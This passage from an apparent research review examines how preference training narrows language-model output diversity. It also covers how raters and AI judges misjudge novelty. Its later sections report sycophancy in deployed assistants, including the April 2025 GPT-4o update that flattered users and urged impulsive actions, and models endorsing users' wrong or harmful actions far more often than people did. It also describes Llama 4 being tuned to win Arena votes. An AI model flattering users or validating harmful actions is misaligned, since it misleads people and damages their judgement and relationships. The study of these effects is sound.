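TruthfulQA is the exception and comes closest to what critics of approval would predict. The base model gave a correct answer at least once for 29% of the questions, and the finished models did so for about 20%. SFT lowered the figure to 24% in Instruct and 22% in Think, and DPO then lowered it to 21% and 14%, so approval is again only part of the explanation. The RL-Zero models stayed close to the base model, at 28–31%. When a model's most common answer is a misconception, giving that answer more often leaves fewer chances to give the correct one.

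Sixteen attempts may also be too few to reveal rare solutions. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models overtook models trained on checkable rewards once both had many attempts.

Variety is useful even among answers that a model can already give. For example, a developer can sample 16 answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, this raised the finished Think model's score by only 0.4 percentage points, because its 16 answers were nearly the same. The base model gained 24 points but still scored lower than the Think model. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off, which both solved about 49% of the algebra problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common answer added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for the other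 model.

### Better stories, fewer kinds

Fiction has no wrong answers, so the removal of errors can't explain the loss of variety in the same way. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 different ones by the Vendi score, while the Think and Instruct models' stories amounted to 2.6. Yet a judge preferred each finished model's story to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

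The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, so the win rates aren't evidence of what readers prefer. The base model is also a weak opponent, since nobody has trained it to write a story on request. Most of the Instruct line's advantage came from imitation, since it won 93% of comparisons after SFT and 97% after DPO, which also reduced variety a little further. The RL-Zero models kept about all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons, as expected, since they weren't rewarded for writing stories.

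Comparing stories one at a time also hides the loss of variety, because a model could win every comparison with the same plot. This does not matter to someone who wants one bedtime story, but an editor who asks for 16 ideas gets fewer than three distinct ones. The stories were of the same broad kind but had different events. They still scored above 1 on a measure of whether texts contradict each other, which means that on balance they made incompatible claims.

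West and Potts (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about the trained models in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, where "aligned" means trained to act as an assistant. Their conclusion is compatible with the 97% because a story can be more competent than another but less original. A judge who sees two stories side by side will notice clumsy prose, but can't tell that the better one resembles the model's other stories.

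### Asking for the variety back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore the lost variety only by changing how they run the finished model. Their main evidence comes from rerunning the Think models with the reasoning switched off. On most tasks the answers stayed about as uniform as before, and accuracy fell, by 32 percentage points in geometry.

The paper reports no recovery on any task, but its results for summaries show some. With reasoning off, embedding distance doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose on both sets of news articles. But the summaries got much worse. On Reddit posts, the share that a model judged better than a human-written reference fell from 38% to 13%. Some of the recovered variety probably came from summaries failing in different ways.

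Developers usually get more varied answers from a finished model by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Slocum and colleagues show why this has limits. They repeatedly asked a model trained with DPO for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, and it kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one story broke down into non-words and fragments of code. The model can pick an absurd token at any step, and one bad choice can spoil the rest of the text.

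Verbalized Sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for typicality bias, changes the prompt instead. When they asked a model for a joke about coffee five times, they got the same pun each time, about a coffee that had been mugged. When they asked for five jokes in one reply, each with its probability, they got five different jokes, including one about a latte in therapy because it had too much foam.

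They argue that training has concentrated the model on the most typical reply to each prompt, and that the typical reply depends on what the prompt requests. When a user asks for one joke, the typical reply is the stock joke, but when a user asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set, since a list of five identical jokes would be strange. They also argue that asking for probabilities leads the model to approximate the spread of jokes it learned in pretraining. A user can get more variety still by asking only for replies with a probability below some threshold.

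In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as the direct prompt and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Zhang and colleagues also report that more capable models benefited more, and that factual accuracy and safety did not decline. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works on commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

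Asking a model for several candidates with their probabilities helps only users who know to do it. Quality also declines when the prompt asks for too many candidates at once, so for creative tasks Zhang and colleagues requested five at a time and repeated the request. About a third of the base model's variety was still missing. The model writes the probabilities as part of its reply, and they may not match the probabilities it actually assigns. Part of the benefit may come from the list itself, because a model that has just written one joke can avoid repeating it.

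The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 separate answers to an unchanged prompt, and the only change they made when running a trained model was to remove its reasoning. Their results show that training changed what the model does by default and that removing its reasoning doesn't restore the range, but not that the model has lost the other answers. Zhang and colleagues recovered many of those answers by changing the request, without retraining the models, so the limit is weak for jokes, poems and stories. The question remains open for hard problems, because a varied list of jokes is no evidence that the same request would produce a rare correct proof.

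### Training for a wider range

Training can also restore variety that earlier training removed. In the Instruct line, SFT raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, apparently because its examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on one or two teacher models. They doubt that broader data will raise the final level, since both lines ended with about a third of the base model's variety. But the two lines shared their first round of SFT and much of their later training, so they are weak evidence that models in general would end near that level.

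*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports a more hopeful result for imitation. It measures variety against people's answers instead of a base model's, dividing how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means human-like variety, and a ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After supervised fine-tuning on at least about 3,000 human answers, all four stayed within 10% of the human level.

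Smaller amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. For the model that began closest to that level on the surveys, the ratio first rose to 2.2 on one of them and came back down only with more data. Enough data should help because, by the underlying theorem, the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. If training reduces that divergence to 0.01, the rates can differ by at most 0.1.

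In the same experiments, two of the four models wrote programs that differed from one another more than correct human solutions did. Before the extra training, the four models' typical ratios on programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, based on how similar the programs were in structure. SFT on human solutions brought both the more varied and the less varied models closer to the human level. A base model's variety is therefore a questionable target, since some of it may be more than the task requires.

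These remedies all work through imitation. Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, keeps the preference data and splits the KL penalty in two, so that variety and closeness to the starting model each have their own weight:

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is larger when they are more varied. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the model gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. If α equals β, the objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF. A larger α gives a majority of raters less influence. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and a share p of raters prefers one of them, training now multiplies that answer's odds by (p/(1−p))^(1/α).

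The earlier geometry problem can be solved only with coordinates. If α and β are both 0.1 and a 60% majority favors classical arguments, about 1.7% of answers use coordinates, and ten attempts have about a 16% chance of including at least one such answer. Doubling α to 0.2 raises the share to about 12% and the chance to about 71%.

The effect is like raising the temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens. Answers keep their order of probability if β is unchanged, and the text remains readable. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, the method gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature on all nine and beat every sampling method in the comparison on six.

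Slocum and colleagues tested whether the extra variety helps to solve problems by training a 7-billion-parameter model and sampling up to 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from a harder collection. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the new method's success rate with 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. It did worse with a single attempt. The extra variety helps only when the developer can run many attempts and has a way to recognise the correct answer.

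The same preference pairs produced more or less variety depending on one setting, which is fairly strong evidence that preference data does not have to narrow a model as much as it usually does. The finding also suggests why developers accept less variety, since most users ask once and read one answer.

Other researchers change which answers count as preferred. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), whose method Karouzos and colleagues list among the proposed remedies, sample several answers to a prompt, then choose a good, rare answer as the preferred one and a poor, common answer as the rejected one. This trains the model towards good answers that it seldom gives, whereas ordinary preference training can make them rarer still. The method needs a judge that can tell rare good answers from rare bad ones; otherwise, it will reward answers for being odd.

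## How people judge novelty in ideas and writing

Raters can misjudge unusual work in two ways. They may mark it down for being unfamiliar, in which case approval and novelty conflict directly. Or they may enjoy it without being able to tell whether it is good, in which case approval training will favour answers that only look original.

Novelty is easily confused with variety. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) defines the two with the same measure of dissimilarity, d:

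diversity = E[d(y, y′)], for two independent answers y and y′ from one model

novelty = E[min d(y, r)], where r ranges over a set of reference answers

A model that always compares time to a pickpocket has almost no diversity, but it scores well on novelty if every metaphor in the reference set compares time to a river. A model that recites ten famous metaphors has diversity without novelty. Neither diversity nor novelty measures value, and the value of a research idea may not be clear until someone has tried it.

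### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) is the largest study of diversity across companies' models. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations in a dataset called Infinity-Chat. For each of 100 requests from the dataset, they had 25 models each write 50 answers, then compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8.

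Models from different companies were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Combining several companies' models may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

These figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a subject. The only baseline Jiang and colleagues gave was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8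 under one sampling method, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

The best-known example from the study is the request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and 90% compared time to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither research group knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

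The similarity between models also doesn't show that approval training caused it. Jiang and colleagues compared finished models with one another rather than with their own earlier stages, and they leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, later training or contamination with other models' text. Companies that train models to imitate similar examples could end up with similar assistants without using any human ratings, and in Olmo 3 imitation removed more variety than preference training did. A shared taste for familiar wording, which the HelpSteer ratings suggest, would also tend to make models more similar.

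The study's human ratings bear more directly on approval. Jiang and colleagues gathered 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, with 25 people judging each item. Raters often disagreed, and reward models matched the average human judgement less well when they did, or when raters thought the answers were about equally good.

Some of that drop occurs simply because the human ratings vary less. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings. In a subset where the human ratings vary half as much and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35, even though the model is no worse. Average ratings are also less precise where raters disagree. The model's errors still matter in training, because a small gap in scores can make one of two equally good answers much more common than the other.

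### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts don't seem to dislike novelty when asked about it directly. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 language-technology researchers each wrote a research proposal. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals on the same topics, and a model rewrote all of them in one style to hide their origin. Then 79 researchers, including some of the proposal writers, reviewed the proposals blind on scales from 1 to 10.

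Reviewers gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, were statistically indistinguishable. Across all the reviews, the overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty but only 0.10 with feasibility. These reviewers largely ignored feasibility and rewarded apparent novelty, which is nearly the opposite of a bias towards the familiar.

The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The model's ideas also seemed more novel individually than as a group. The system generated 4,000 candidates on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, and reviewers each saw too few proposals to notice the repetition.

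In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | Model ideas, before → after |
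|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the model's early lead disappeared than that people had better ideas.

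Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak gains, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Changes made during the experiments explain little of the drop. The researchers altered only experimental details, and the conclusion held without the six model ideas whose planned human evaluation had been removed.

Selection might explain some of it, since the system submitted its highest-ranked ideas, and the ideas that look best out of many are likely to look better than they are. But when Si and colleagues later tested the ranking method against the reviewers' scores, the two agreed only 53% of the time, so the method can't have selected strongly for what impressed reviewers.

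This is the clearest evidence that raters can reward apparent novelty that fails in use. Training on the first set of reviews would have pushed a model towards the kind of proposal that lost most when tried. The raters misjudged these proposals because they lacked the results, not because of ignorance or extreme haste, since they were experts with about half an hour per review. But the evidence is limited to prompting research and a 2024 model, and without a base model for comparison it can't show whether approval training made the proposals so appealing.

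### Judging proposals at scale

Carrying out research ideas is expensive, so most evaluations judge only the proposals. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, 100 hours of work plus the completion bonus came to about $2,600 per project, before computing costs.

The largest of these is *Ideation Arena*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in which 105 computer science researchers made more than 6,000 blind comparisons of proposals from 24 AI systems. The systems all worked from the same lists of paper titles and abstracts. GPT-5.1 came first. The ratings the systems received for novelty, feasibility, significance and overall quality correlated above 0.95 with one another, and overall quality tracked specificity especially closely. The weakest systems wrote short or vague proposals, while the strongest gave formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans.

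Chen and colleagues take the high correlations as a sign of general reasoning ability. Raters may instead have formed one impression of each proposal and applied it to every question. They had to judge novelty without looking up other papers, so a detailed proposal could easily seem more original than it was. When comparing systems of similar strength, they chose the longer proposal 53–59% of the time. The comparisons included no human ideas, and nobody carried the proposals out. The ranking therefore measures how well each system's proposals persuade experts before they are tested, the stage at which Si's reviewers went wrong.

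Models' judgments are a worse signal than the experts'. The best of 14 models matched the researchers' overall preferences 73% of the time, and only three matched their feasibility judgments more than 60% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written paper reviews focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

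In October 2026, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested six models as judges of novelty in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They selected highly rated papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Most reviewers of each paper had praised its originality, and none had disputed it. They paired each paper with either a poorly rated paper that reviewers had called unoriginal or an idea that an older Claude model had generated in one attempt.

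One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to pick the novel one. A second prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On the pairs with generated ideas, leaving out the reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict 56% of the time and reduced its accuracy by 53 percentage points, to below chance. Two conflicting verdicts can't both be right, so this instability would be a problem even if some of the labels were wrong.

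The obvious remedies did little. More reasoning improved the judge's accuracy by at most 7 points, and giving it related papers improved accuracy by at most 16. Sometimes the papers led to a wrong judgment. One judge first rated an idea as new, as the reviewers had, but after being given one paper on each half of the idea, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

A computer science professor reviewed a sample of 30 pairs, 25 of which the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the published paper every time, spending about ten minutes on each pair. The comparison was easy, since it set some of the conference's best papers against quick ideas from an older model, but the result shows that the models made errors even though there was a visible difference.

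### General readers and trained writers

A reader's reaction to a poem or story is better evidence of its value than a reviewer's guess is of an experiment's value, but the reaction still depends on who is reading and what they believe about the author.

In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who didn't know the source of ten poems rated the AI-written ones 5.30 out of 7 and the human-written ones 4.18. They also attributed the AI poems to humans more often than the human ones. But ratings were 0.81 points higher when participants were told that named poets had written the poems than when they were told an AI program had. This effect was about 70% as large as the difference between the two sets of poems. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, cites a similar 2024 finding by Porter and Machery that non-experts preferred GPT-3.5's poems for their beauty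 and rhythm.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compares general and expert taste in prose. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same task. Twenty-eight readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers made a total of 10,920 blind judgements.

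The study reports odds ratios, which the table converts to the chance that a reader preferred the model's excerpt for writing quality.

| How the model learned the style | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

When models were only prompted, general readers and trained writers had opposite preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study with 131 lay judges, examined the reasons people gave. General readers mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The general readers' preference for ease may partly reflect typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text.

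Because the two groups' tastes differ, a developer could reverse the effect of training by hiring different raters, without changing the algorithm. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and raters prefer the first to the second as often as these readers preferred the prompted models to the human writers. Under the idealised formula with β at 0.1, training on the general readers' votes would raise the first style from 50% to about 94%, while training on the trained writers' votes would nearly eliminate it. In a mixed panel, the general readers would prevail unless the trained writers cast about a quarter of the votes or more.

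The trained writers' votes are probably also more informative, because they agreed with one another more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. However, low agreement may reflect varied tastes rather than carelessness.

Fine-tuning on one author's books, which trains a model to imitate text without any reward for human approval, brought the groups' judgments closer together. An AI detector recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. So the trained writers had objected to the models' default style, including its clichés, rather than to something every model must produce. The study had no base models, so it is unknown whether approval training created that style. Success at this task also doesn't demonstrate originality, because the task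 was to sound like an existing author.

### Training on taste and surprise

Few experiments turn these differences in taste into a reward. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had then edited, treating each edited version as better than its original. The best reward model reached 74% accuracy on 4,729 judgements of writing quality, most of them by experts. General-purpose language models scored close to chance, and one rated a model's imitation of the Nobel-winning writer Annie Ernaux above a passage by Ernaux herself.

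They then used the reward model to choose among revised drafts. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores indicated a large difference in quality. A model can therefore learn expert taste from a fairly small number of edits. But the experiment only selected drafts, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained against this reward long enough to exploit its errors.

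Other researchers reward creativity explicitly. Ordinary preference training favours the chosen answer even when neither answer is creative. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the DPO loss to include separately weighted scores for the chosen answer's diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. The quality score matters because nonsense is also surprising. Developers still have to decide how much weight to give quality.

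A language model can also score creativity. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) used reinforcement learning in which a language model scored how well answers connected distant ideas. These scores correlated at 0.78 with people's creativity ratings on a sample of stories, and accuracy on the training tasks rose along with the reward. This suggests that a creativity reward need not make answers worse. But the reward still imitates human judgement, so comparing it with people's ratings would not reveal mistakes that people and the judging model share.

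A reward based only on taste may be too narrow, even for fiction. *RLMR* (2025) combined a reward model for writing quality with a more objective check on whether the text followed the user's instructions. In human evaluation of 200 outputs, models trained only on the writing reward followed instructions less well than models trained on both. They also produced satisfactory content less often, although the writing reward was supposed to cover content.

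Experts' first impressions of research ideas failed because they came before the results, so later approval might be a better signal. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as that signal. From 2.1 million papers, they formed 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They then trained models to predict which paper had more citations, given the titles and abstracts. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70% to 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4's, and the model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended.

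Tong and colleagues then used such a judge to train a second model to propose follow-up research. For each prompt, the second model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of the other ideas it beat. The trained model's ideas won more comparisons for potential impact than those of the model it started from.

Citations come closer to a grounded reward than a reviewer's first impression, because other researchers have had time to read the work and build on it. But fashionable topics also attract more citations, and an unfamiliar idea can go uncited for years. The judge was trained on published papers about completed research, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that judges can behave quite differently on generated ideas. A proposal that nobody has carried out has no citations to check the judge against, so the trained model's ideas would still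 need a trial like the one Si and colleagues ran.

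## Deployed assistants and the claim that they are designed to please

Few of the models in these training experiments ever reached the public. The complaint that language models are designed to please is mostly about products such as ChatGPT, and it combines four claims:

- Developers want their models to please users.
- The training signal rewards pleasing answers.
- The finished models agree with users and flatter them more than a good adviser would.
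- Pleasing people is all that the models do.

Claims about what a company intends, what its training rewards, and how its model behaves on a particular topic each need their own evidence. A company can forbid flattery and still reward it by accident during training, and a model that flatters people about their relationships may still correct their arithmetic.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against flattery. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, the assistant should help users rather than flatter them or agree with them all the time. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. The constitution also rules out white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift.

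These published rules also affect training. OpenAI rewards answers for following the Model Spec, and Anthropic uses post-training to try to bring its models in line with its constitution. Part of the training at both companies is therefore meant to discourage flattery.

Commercial pressure may work against these rules. Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt a product and keep using it. In their experiments, people were more willing to return to a model that took their side.

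Users do ask for honesty, however. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imagined AI model. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. They meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. The answers were brief and concerned AI in general, and someone who asks for the truth in a survey may still prefer agreement after a quarrel with a sister.

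The strength of the commercial pressure probably depends on whether users notice the flattery. Obvious flattery can embarrass a company, as it did OpenAI in April 2025. If users mistake flattery for an honest opinion, it can raise satisfaction without causing complaints.

### Models tuned to win votes

The clearest case of a developer trying to please people is a version of Meta's Llama 4. Meta's launch announcement in April 2025, quoted in Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models using its visitors' votes.

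The leaderboard ranked an experimental version that Meta said it had optimised for "conversationality", and Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AI News reported.

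Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Meta therefore intended this version to please voters. The gap between the two rankings shows how many votes a change of style can win, but because both rankings measure approval, it cannot show whether the more popular version was less accurate. Meta chose a different version for release, which suggests that winning votes was not its only aim.

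A developer can also select for approval without training on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Providers did not have to publish every score, so a company could try many variants and publish only the most popular, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of answers.

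To see how much this could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena's operators replied in *Our response* that the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was only statistical noise.

The operators are right about the noise, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from it. Both intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 10 points. With 27 identical variants, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Real variants differ in how much people like them, so choosing the best can also increase actual popularity. The size of that gain is unclear, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for it.

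Singh and colleagues also tested the value of the site's data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of examples and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
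|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate but did not improve its general knowledge, so a model can rise on the leaderboard without becoming more capable overall. The gain may still reflect real improvement on the kinds of questions Arena users ask. The model was also trained by imitation and was not rewarded for winning votes.

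Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclosed this. The operators say any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that larger companies simply submit more.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

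OpenAI first explained the failure in general terms, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called that explanation "paper thin". It added that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some users' delusions and that the update made this problem much worse.

In the longer account it published on 2 May, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that clicks can favour agreeable answers and that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery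 worse.

This is direct evidence from a developer that one of its training signals rewarded pleasing answers and that another had restrained them. OpenAI doesn't say what the main signal measured, so it may also have included human preference, perhaps from trained raters, who have less reason than the user to enjoy the flattery.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed only the clicks. The clicks are a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown. OpenAI also says they are useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

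OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the launch. The model did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers thought the model's tone and style felt "slightly off", but none explicitly reported flattery. A small number of users tried the new model in a trial and seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against these favourable results and launched the update.

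Human approval therefore influenced the product twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to release it. If training taught the model to win clicks, a trial that counted clicks was unlikely to reveal a problem. The testers came closer to finding one because they compared the model with a standard of good behaviour instead of asking only whether they liked it.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reason to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models early and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to long-term satisfaction in user feedback. Long-term satisfaction is closer to a grounded reward than an immediate click is, though a person can remain satisfied with bad advice for years.

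### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured what they call social sycophancy in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The term covers a model's approval of the user's actions or self-image, not only of a factual claim. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope to hear the opposite, so a model can flatter them by contradicting the statement.

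They used three collections of text. The first was 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply from a professional columnist or a highly rated Reddit comment. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided that the poster was. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dubious actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. GPT-4o labelled the models' answers to the advice requests and the statements, and people checked a sample of its labels.

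Among advice replies that took a clear position, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. In one post, the user had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. The community blamed the user, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. On the harmful statements, the models endorsed the action in 47% of answers that took a clear position.

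Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a gap in percentage points, though news reports have also given it as a percentage increase. For the advice requests, they report a difference of 48%, which matches the gap between 39% and 87%, whereas the relative increase would be over 120%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated. They don't explain how they reached 49, but it is the rounded average of their results for the three collections (48, 51 and 47).

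The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also lists the answers that took no clear side, which the main figures exclude. Including them changes the results for the advice requests.

| Source of advice | Endorsed the action | Did not endorse it | No clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 5% | 77% |
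| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |

The models praised users' actions about twice as often as people did, but the more striking difference is that they criticised those actions only about a sixth as often. Someone seeking advice from these models would seldom hear that a plan was wrong, even though most replies contained no explicit praise.

The human responses used for comparison, popular Reddit comments and newspaper columns, may be blunter than advice from a friend or a counsellor, and they mostly reflect American norms. The 51% result for the Reddit posts could also reflect poor moral judgement as well as flattery, because a model that guessed at random would side with the user half the time. Accuracy on posts where the community sided with the user would help to separate these explanations.

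These results also don't show that approval training caused the flattery. The study compared finished models with people, not with the same models before preference training. The GPT-4o version it tested dates from November 2024, several months before the update that added the click reward, so this reward can't explain the result for GPT-4o.

### Why people preferred the flattering version

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either defended the man or, like the Reddit community, blamed him. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with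 a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or morally unacceptable.

| Effect of agreement, compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined disputes. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a critical reply and 50% after a flattering one. The effects were similar when the researchers said that a person had written the reply, and a warmer or colder tone made no significant difference. The researchers measured stated intentions and one written message, but did not follow what happened to the relationships.

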